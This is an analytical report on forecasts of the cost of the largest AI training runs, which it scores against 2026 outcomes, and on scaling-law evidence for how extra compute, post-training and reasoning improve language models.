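In spring 2024, Epoch AI's median projection was that the hardware cost of the most expensive training run would reach $140 billion by 2030. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) quotes Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, calling this figure "a naive extrapolation based on historical data." The projection extended the existing trend in cost. Compute in the largest runs was growing 4-fold a year and efficiency was improving 1.3-fold a year, so cost was growing by 4 ÷ 1.3, or roughly 3-fold a year.

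In the same year Cottier and colleagues, most of whom also worked at Epoch AI, projected an amortised cost of about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The two forecasts differ 140-fold, mostly because they are for different dates. At 2.4-fold a year, $1 billion at the start of 2027 grows to $21 billion by the middle of 2030. Different growth rates can account for the rest. GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million in March 2023 would grow to $23 billion by mid-2030 at 2.4-fold a year, and to about $140 billion at the other forecast's faster rate.

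In the $140 billion projection, "hardware cost" probably means an amortised cost rather than the price of buying the hardware. Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 cost $800 million, so a purchase price of $140 billion would imply growth of only 2-fold a year, whereas Cottier and colleagues found that purchase prices had grown 2.5-fold a year. If the projection is an amortised cost, the cluster behind the run would cost well over $1 trillion.

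This trend has to slow eventually. Lennart Heim, who studied compute trends with Sevilla, warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of one new model could in theory exceed the GDP of the United States around the mid-2030s. Extrapolation can't show when the slowdown will come, and small errors in the growth rate compound. Growth of 3.1-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold makes the result six times as large after seven years.

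### Multiplying from one generation to the next

In February 2024, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used the training costs of OpenAI's earlier models to estimate that GPT-6 would cost $75 billion to train. He put the cost of GPT-2 at $40,000, GPT-3 at $4 million and GPT-4 at $100 million. For GPT-5, which was still secret, he used $2.5 billion, from what he called "one extremely unreliable estimate". By these figures, each model cost 25 to 100 times as much as the one before. Alexander assumed that each later model would cost 30 times as much as the last, which gave $75 billion for GPT-6 and about $2 trillion for GPT-7.

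In November 2025, in another post on the blog, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimated GPT-6's cost at $25 billion to $75 billion. He gave no new derivation, as he needed only a rough figure to show that $25 million of safety testing would add about 0.1% to the cost of a model.

Alexander's numbers are closest to rental costs. The cloud company Lambda had estimated $4.6 million for GPT-3, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI's amortised figures are $2 million for GPT-3 and $40 million for GPT-4.

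The dollar steps are based on growth in compute, which increased about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT. Cost grew more slowly because chips became cheaper. If a generation takes three years and price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, 100 times the compute costs about 30 times as much, which is Alexander's multiplier.

GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, so a model two full generations later, at 100 times the compute per generation, would take about 2×10²⁹. Renting that much compute would cost about $65 billion in 2030, when a dollar should buy roughly 3×10¹⁸ FLOP, and about $145 billion in 2028. Alexander's range therefore makes sense for a model of that size that arrives around 2030. He warned in 2024 that OpenAI might call a smaller model GPT-6.

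### Paying for one step at a time

Trend lines and multipliers don't explain why anyone would pay for such a run. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, offered a reason in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Shulman said a company only has to decide whether its last run went well enough to justify the next, larger one, so nobody has to decide today whether to spend $100 billion on a model.

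Shulman was sure that runs would reach $1 billion. Large technology companies already had research budgets of tens of billions, and people at Google and Microsoft said that one percentage point of the search market was worth about a billion dollars. He thought $100 billion was also within reach, since it equalled several years of those companies' existing research budgets. But they would spend that much only if larger models kept improving and opened up new uses, such as driving cars or doing much of software engineers' work. At most, such uses could replace the world's entire wage bill, which he put at $50 trillion to $70 trillion a year.

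He did not define the cost of a run, but he remarked that $100 billion would take up a significant fraction of the world's capacity to make advanced chips, which suggests he was thinking of buying hardware.

Alexander compared the same process to an epidemic. If each generation of AI attracts enough new investment, or lowers the cost of the next one enough, spending keeps multiplying. If it does neither, the boom ends, and larger models arrive only as fast as chip factories and algorithms improve. Shulman could imagine the growth in spending stopping at $100 billion, because much of the rapid growth comes from moving money, chips and researchers into AI from elsewhere, which can happen only once. If spending $100 billion did not produce AI that speeds up AI research, he expected growth to slow towards the rate of the wider economy.

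The argument includes no dates, and it makes the decisions look easier than they are. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. If costs triple every year, a company has to commit to hardware for a run nine times as expensive as today's before seeing the results of the runs in between.

### Pricing the cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the highest figures by counting the cost of the whole cluster. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he calls it a mistake to quote only the rental cost of a run. He argues that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and that the developer also needs the cluster for experiments, failed runs and other models.

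He estimated the cost of the GPT-4 cluster in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100, at $1 an hour for two to three years comes to about $500 million. So does buying 10,000 H100-equivalents at $25,000 each and doubling the total to cover the building, power and network. From there he let compute grow tenfold every two years:

| Around | H100-equivalents | Cost of the cluster | Power |
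|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 0.1 gigawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, would probably be enough for AGI. A three-month run on a $100 billion cluster would use up about $8 billion of the hardware's value, or cost about $17 billion at rental prices. Such a run would cost $50 billion in rent if the cluster cost about $300 billion.

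In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) instead forecast a leading AI company's total annual spending on compute, including the compute used to serve customers. Romeo Dean wrote the forecast to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within three years. He expected this spending to rise from $16 billion in 2025 to $40 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027.

Unlike Aschenbrenner, he started by estimating the supply of chips. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5-fold, so the company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. Because chips get cheaper, spending would grow only about 2.4-fold a year, the same rate that Cottier and colleagues found for single runs.

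Single runs in Dean's forecast cost much less than $100 billion. The largest run under way in 2026 uses 2×10²⁸ FLOP. Elsewhere he forecasts that the company will buy 4×10²⁸ FLOP that year for $30 billion (less than the $40 billion in his cost projection), so the run would cost about $15 billion.

### When the lines reach $50 billion

With a starting cost and a growth rate, the date follows from one formula:

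years = ln(target ÷ starting cost) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If the cost of a training run starts at $1 billion in 2026 and grows 2.4-fold a year, it reaches $50 billion in about 4.5 years (ln(50) ÷ ln(2.4)) and $100 billion in about 5.3 years. At 3.5-fold a year, the rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, it takes 3.1 and 3.7 years.

The starting cost depends on the measure. GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.9 billion amortised or $1.5 billion to rent. Its cluster would have cost about $6.5 billion, based on 100,000 GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100. At the 1.7 kilowatts per chip that Dean allows, those GPUs draw 0.17 gigawatts, which is then multiplied by Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt. The chip count comes from Greg Brockman, who described the training run as OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs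 were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

The table counts from the model's release in September 2026. The lowest starting figure is the amortised cost of Grok 4.

| Starting cost | $50 billion at 2.4-fold | $100 billion at 2.4-fold | $50 billion at 3.5-fold | $100 billion at 3.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 5.3 years (2031) | 6.1 years (2032) | 3.7 years (2030) | 4.2 years (2030) |
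| $1 billion | 4.5 years (2031) | 5.3 years (2031) | 3.1 years (2029) | 3.7 years (2030) |
| $1.5 billion (rental) | 4.0 years (2030) | 4.8 years (2031) | 2.8 years (2029) | 3.4 years (2030) |
| $6.5 billion (cluster) | 2.3 years (2029) | 3.1 years (2029) | 1.6 years (2028) | 2.2 years (2028) |

Doubling the starting cost brings every date forward by about ten months at the slower growth rate and about seven months at the faster one, so uncertainty about what Astra cost has a fairly small effect. Switching from amortised cost to cluster cost moves the dates by one and a half to two years, as much as the disagreement about growth rates does.

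### The record so far

Most of these forecasts covered 2026, so it is possible to score them.

| Forecast | What it gave for 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold yearly growth from GPT-4 (Cottier and colleagues) | $0.9 billion amortised in September | about $0.9 billion for GPT-6 Astra |
| 3.1-fold yearly growth from GPT-4 (Sevilla, in Meyer) | $2 billion amortised in September | the same |
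| GPT-6 (Astral Codex Ten) | $25–75 billion, closest to rental | about $1.5 billion |
| Largest cluster (Situational Awareness) | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 million |
| Leading company's yearly compute bill (Dean) | $40 billion | $50 billion planned by OpenAI |
| Largest finished run (Dean) | 4×10²⁷ FLOP by February | 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP by September |

The forecasts of clusters and company budgets were about right or too low, but those of single runs were too high, except for the slow trend line. The trend line's success is partly luck, because the $0.9 billion for Astra is a rough figure scaled up from Grok 4.

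Dean's two rows show that he got the size of the leading company right but greatly overestimated how much of its compute would go to one model. He assumed that 40% of a leading company's compute would go to training runs. In his forecast, the run that ended in February 2026 used roughly 650,000 H100-equivalents for about eight months. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, and at 35% utilisation they would have needed about four months.

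Alexander's figure was at least 17 times too high for the model that OpenAI named GPT-6. That model, Astra, used about 47 times the compute of GPT-4, which is less than one full 100-fold step. By Alexander's definition it would be a late GPT-5, though he expected even that to cost $2.5 billion.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has made the boldest public predictions about training costs. In August 2023 he expected models costing more than $1 billion in 2024 and said that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model", as Meyer recounts. In 2024 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that costs would approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, according to The Decoder. Later that year, ITPro reported, he expected costs to reach both $10 billion and $100 billion during "2025, 2026, maybe 2027".

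The models came later and cost less than forecast. Amodei has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train", according to Epoch AI's list of large models. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and renting H100s for 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. The first known run to cost around $1 billion came one to two years late, in 2025 or 2026, depending on whether one counts rent or amortised cost. No known run has cost $10 billion.

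Amodei's forecasts look more accurate if his numbers describe a company's yearly spending on R&D compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). His figures for 2025 and 2026 also match the price of Astra's cluster. But he was talking about what models cost to train, and Cottier and colleagues took his $1 billion figure to be an amortised cost, so a charitable reading is hard to justify.

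### Why budgets outgrew single runs

OpenAI's planned spending on compute this year has already reached $50 billion. Astra's final run accounts for about 3% of that.

Part of the reason is that a cluster outlasts a run, so four months of training use up only about a tenth of its value. The other part is how companies divide their compute. If half goes to R&D and a tenth of that half goes to final runs, final runs account for 5% of the total. A company would then need a compute budget of $1 trillion a year to spend $50 billion on final runs, even if it trained only one model. If final runs made up 40% of the total, Dean's figure, $125 billion would be enough.

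Developers could put far more of their chips into one run, but they have good reasons not to. Yafah Edelman, head of data and trends at Epoch AI, explained some of them on its podcast with Sevilla in 2025. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a run that starts later goes faster, and until then the chips can do other work. A model also needs a lot of work after pretraining to be useful to customers, and a company in a close race does not want to wait six months before starting that work. Edelman considered three to six months a reasonable length for a run, with diminishing returns beyond that.

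Construction times widen the gap further when spending is rising fast, because a company pays for data centres years before it releases a model trained in them. This year's spending is therefore for the models of 2027 and 2028. Edelman believed in 2025 that OpenAI already had clusters far larger than any it had used for training.

### Is the growth slowing?

Edelman expected the 5-fold yearly growth in training compute to slow within two years. Much of that growth had come from longer runs, and runs had become about as long as developers wanted. Without further lengthening, compute would grow 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year. Dividing by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in price-performance gives cost growth of 1.7-fold to 2-fold a year. From $1 billion in September 2026, the cost of a run would reach $50 billion between 2032 and 2034 and $100 billion between 2033 and 2035.

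The models released since then fit this view. Astra used 1.9 times the compute of Grok 4 and came out fourteen months later, equivalent to 1.7-fold growth a year. The supply of chips is also growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

OpenAI even scaled back for a time. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier to a disappointed public. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5's pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP if it had followed the old pattern. Epoch AI attributes the reversal to a change in method. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the reinforcement learning and other work that follows it.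 Then they found ways to get better results from extra post-training, and could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and didn't have time for the additional experiments and data needed to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

Amodei has also become more cautious. According to Fortune (2026), he told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending less aggressively than its rivals because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

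The same Epoch AI analysis of GPT-5 contains the best argument that the slowdown is temporary. Scaling up post-training at first added little to total compute because post-training started out so small. On one estimate, developers could increase it tenfold every four months, which would take it from a hundredth of pretraining compute to an equal amount in eight months. After that, tripling post-training roughly doubles total compute, so further gains require much more compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Astra almost certainly did, since GPT-4.5 probably took a little less than Grok 4.

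Developers also have plenty of room to catch up. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, could deliver about 5.5×10²⁷ FLOP in four months at 35% utilisation, nearly six times the compute of Astra. Renting that much capacity for four months would cost about $9 billion. Meta's Hyperion should have more than twice the computing power of Colossus 2 by January 2028, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents, still well short of the 10 million Aschenbrenner expected around that year.

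Epoch AI's dashboard still shows compute growing 5-fold a year, but that figure is an average since 2020, so a recent change would take time to show up in it. A larger run may also be missing from the data. Among the known models, growth appears to have slowed since mid-2025, but the evidence is a handful of releases, and one large run could reverse the trend. Even with slower growth, Sevilla and Edelman thought a run of 10²⁹ FLOP likely by the end of the decade. Reaching that size from Astra would take 3-fold growth a year, the top of Edelman's range, and renting the compute for the run would cost about $30 billion.

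OpenAI's next large model will be a good test of whether training compute can grow at close to its old rate. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after Astra. Using all of them for four months would provide about 4×10²⁷ FLOP and cost about $6 billion in rent. If OpenAI released such a model by late 2027, compute would have grown about 4-fold in a year, close to the old trend. If it divides the chips among experiments, customers and several smaller models, as it has done so far, growth will stay nearer to Edelman's estimate.

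## The evidence that more compute makes better models

Developers will pay for much larger training runs only if they expect much better models. The strongest evidence that larger runs would produce them comes from experiments in which researchers trained hundreds of models of different sizes and measured how well each one predicted text. Comparisons of released models are weaker evidence because those models differ in many ways besides compute.

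### What the scaling experiments varied

The experiments measure loss, the average error of a model's predictions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 if the probability is 50% and 2.3 if it is 10%. The model's loss on a text is the average over all the text's tokens.

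Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law, so multiplying the parameters, data or compute by a fixed factor cut the loss by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it by 5%, as long as there was enough data. Ten times the compute, divided well between a larger model and more data, cut it by 11%. The network's shape mattered very little at a fixed number of parameters, and varying the ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the loss only slightly.

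*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for several different lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOP, and varied the size of the model within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size and rose for smaller or larger models. Third, they fitted a formula to all the losses.

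All three analyses by Hoffmann and colleagues indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to the earlier team's learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the model's updates shrinks during training. The earlier team used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they were.

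DeepMind tested its conclusion on a much larger model. The lab had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also did better on 58 of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests.

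Chinchilla used about 190 times as much compute as the largest of the nine fixed budgets, so this was a real test of extrapolation. It also shows that compute alone doesn't determine how good a model is, since Gopher used just as much. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the two models used different optimisers (the rule for adjusting parameters) and slightly different mixtures of text. There were also only two runs at that scale, with none in between to check the curve.

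### What ten times more compute does to the loss

The formula from the third analysis is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, where A sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B and β do the same for finite data.

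The constants DeepMind published for this formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and repeated the fit. DeepMind's program had averaged its errors instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which added to the error. The published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two analyses implied about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The corrected fit also implies about 20. Its constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

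With Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the model term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075, so the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.974. To use ten times the compute, we multiply both N and D by √10, or about 3.16. The model term falls to 0.055 and the data term to 0.049, which lowers the predicted loss to 1.921. The table shows two more tenfold increases.

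| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9×10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 5.9×10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 5.9×10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 5.9×10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.046 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor, so the absolute gains shrink from 0.053 to 0.035 to 0.023. The first increase lowers the total loss by 2.7%. The 2020 equation, which has no floor, predicts an 11% reduction at every step.

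Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, derives a shorter version for developers who always choose the best split between parameters and tokens:

L ≈ E + K/C^κ, where κ = αβ/(α + β)

Here C is compute and K is a constant. The corrected values give κ = 0.178, so halving the loss above the floor takes about 50 times the compute.

Other groups have found similar curves with newer methods. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the start-up Magic reports training models with one recipe at about 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Loss on private program code fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models that cut text into tokens differently. The last improvement was less than half the one before it. This is a sharper slowdown than the formula predicts, but four runs are too few to say whether it will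 continue. Magic estimates that its recipe needs about 48 times less compute than that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, to reach the same loss on this code. Each scaling law therefore applies to one recipe, and a better recipe gives lower loss for the same compute.

### From loss to ability

A fall of 0.053 in loss means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. This small advantage multiplies over a passage, so the larger model gives an average stretch of 100 tokens about 190 times the probability that the smaller one does.

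The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher, only 0.026 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Long tasks can magnify small improvements even more. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of 50-step tasks without a mistake, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61%.

The loss can also fall without much practical benefit. It is an average over all tokens, and a model can lower it by getting better at guessing names, formatting or common phrases. A multiple-choice score depends partly on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options, which the loss on the correct answer doesn't measure.

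Models with lower loss tend to score higher on benchmarks. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared models of different sizes, designs and training data, and found a correlation of about −0.95 between benchmark scores and loss, measured by how well the models compress text. The relationship was close to linear. If it remains so, smaller improvements in loss will bring smaller improvements in benchmark scores, and any large jump in usefulness will have to come from models becoming reliable enough for particular tasks. The study compares existing models, so something else that the better compressors share, such as cleaner training data, could explain part of the correlation.

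### How much compute explains among released models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading companies owe their position to compute or to private techniques. The three MIT researchers collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with estimates of training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They left out reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out long working before they answer. They then fitted the equation

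ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The period term captures progress shared by the whole field, the developer term captures the lasting advantage of one company (the "secret sauce"), and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model.

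The estimate for β was 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplied the odds by 2.2, raising a score of 50% to 69%. Compute explained 32% of the variation among all 809 models, and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Nearly half of the variation in the full sample was specific to individual models. Even within one company, and after adjusting for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of compute efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th.

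At the frontier, compute seemed to matter much more. The best model in the first year of the sample, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%. The best in the last period, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. The paper estimates that extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company technique 0.3, while GPT-4.5's poorer use of compute than OpenAI's other models subtracted 1.3. The paper concludes that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

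That figure depends on two uncertain inputs, the compute used to train GPT-4.5 and the value of β. It uses an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4×10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI believes the model took slightly less than Grok 4's 5×10²⁶. Using Grok 4's figure lowers the contribution of compute from 2.9 to 2.2. The value of β varies with the models included. It was only 0.47 among the 61 larger models from major developers, compared with 1.10 among the 61 smaller ones, so each tenfold increase in compute brought a smaller gain among the larger models. With both the lower compute figure and the lower β, extra compute explains 1.3 of the 2.5, or about half of the gain.

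Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from that outside source, and compute was still the largest factor at the frontier. But the sample is smaller than it appears, because 770 of the entries on the public leaderboard they used are versions of 211 base models. Companies that buy more compute also tend to hire more researchers and collect better data at the same time. The developer term controls for a company's lasting advantages, but not for improvements that arrive along with its bigger clusters. Compute probably accounts for at least half of the progress at the frontier up to early 2025, but this kind of data can't support a much more precise claim.

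### The capability index

That study sensibly left out reasoning models, but its results therefore don't capture the recent speed-up in progress. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

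The growth of compute in the largest training runs did not speed up in the same way. If 5-fold yearly growth had been adding 6 points a year, it should have kept adding 6. Something else must have added the rest, and there are several candidates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months. Two of these use more compute, though in different places, and the index would rise the same way whichever was responsible.

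In the same analysis, one of four measures, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of task. If so, the extra points come partly from training on particular kinds of tasks, and the index overstates how general the improvement is.

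The timing at individual companies also suggests that progress sped up because of a change in training method. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong split the index by developer and found that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 while Anthropic's did not change. Anthropic's rate then doubled in late 2025. This fits the idea that each company sped up when it learned to do reinforcement learning at scale, although there is little data for any single company.

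### Why GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less compute

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are the hardest models to reconcile with the view that compute determines performance. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was clearly better at coding and search, and very probably took less compute to train. GPT-4.5 was also poor value compared with its competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI seemed to consider it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

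Epoch AI explains the reversal by comparing the cost of improving a model at two stages of training. Suppose a model like GPT-4.5 uses $200 million of compute for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Tripling the pretraining costs another $400 million. Tripling the post-training costs another $4 million and, with the methods that appeared in late 2024, helps at least as much, so any developer would start with post-training. By the same rough estimate, the new methods let a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training match the original $202 million model.

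The advantage lasts only while post-training is small. This account fits the events well, but Epoch AI put it together afterwards from rough estimates, and the tenfold saving varies between benchmarks. A proper test would apply the same recipe to both sizes of model, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen that done.

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 but were far more capable. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used much more compute than these models without clearly beating them. xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run of 2025, was a strong model but not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result".

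Final training compute is therefore a poor guide to which of two models from about the same date is better. A weaker version of the compute-centric view still holds, which is that each method gives better results with more compute, and developers first use compute where it adds the most improvement. Counting only the final run also understates the compute behind models like GPT-5. A large model can write training data for a smaller one, and the smaller model's total then leaves out the compute used for the large one. OpenAI's R&D compute grew in 2025 even though its flagship model got smaller.

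### The return to pretraining in 2026

OpenAI went back to larger runs with GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026 it published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). The post gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 before any reinforcement learning, which is direct evidence about their pretraining. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's because the test text is program code, which is easier to predict than prose.

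As the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token rose from 40% to 47%. That small change separates GPT-4 from a model that does original mathematics, although reinforcement learning accounts for part of the difference between the finished products.

Researchers at METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models over time (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

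OpenAI plotted its losses against dates rather than compute, and Raschka regrets that there is no version with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without one, we can't say how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs. Growth in compute alone is unlikely to explain it, because with the corrected Chinchilla exponents, doubling the compute removes only about 12% of the loss above the floor. Better data could explain much of the fall. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in controlled runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP that data had improved efficiency more than model design had since 2019.

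*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), also on LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, on clusters that had since grown. Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, in similar terms. If so, the steep line reflects catching up and should flatten. Pachocki is more hopeful and thinks a similar "avalanche" of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

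The capability indices show no clear jump to match this improvement in pretraining, the sharpest on record. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggestion that models may differ in how well they turn longer answers into better results. A model with excellent pretraining could then score no higher than its rivals if it gained less from thinking for longer. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it has not yet been tested.

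### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart, and of the compute used to answer the questions in the other. These were controlled comparisons within one system, but OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders couldn't work out how much compute a given gain required.

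On the 2024 AIME, a high school mathematics exam, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% when its answer was the most common one from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. Going from one attempt to 64 raised the score by nine points. Making about 16 times as many attempts again, and adding the scoring program, raised it by another ten.

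Repeated attempts help most when there is a way to recognise a correct answer. If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A checker that runs the code or verifies the proof will find the correct answer. Essays and business plans usually have no such checker, so most of the benefit disappears.

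OpenAI had earlier found that picking the best of 100 solutions helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A model with 30 times the parameters needs at least 30 times the training compute, or 900 times if its data grow in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. It also costs about 30 times as much to run. Making 100 attempts with the smaller model costs 100 times as much per answer as making one, but adds nothing to the cost of training. The extra attempts are therefore far cheaper for a few very valuable questions, but the larger model may be cheaper for billions of routine ones, which is one reason to pay for a large training run.

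Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a recent estimate of how much these methods contribute together. It compares reasoning models that have public parameters and the same pretraining loss. Their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose over time, at 52% of the rate for the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the recent progress among these models came from something other than lower pretraining loss. Ivanov warns that the figure may not apply to the leading closed models.

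Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, makes the same distinction in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

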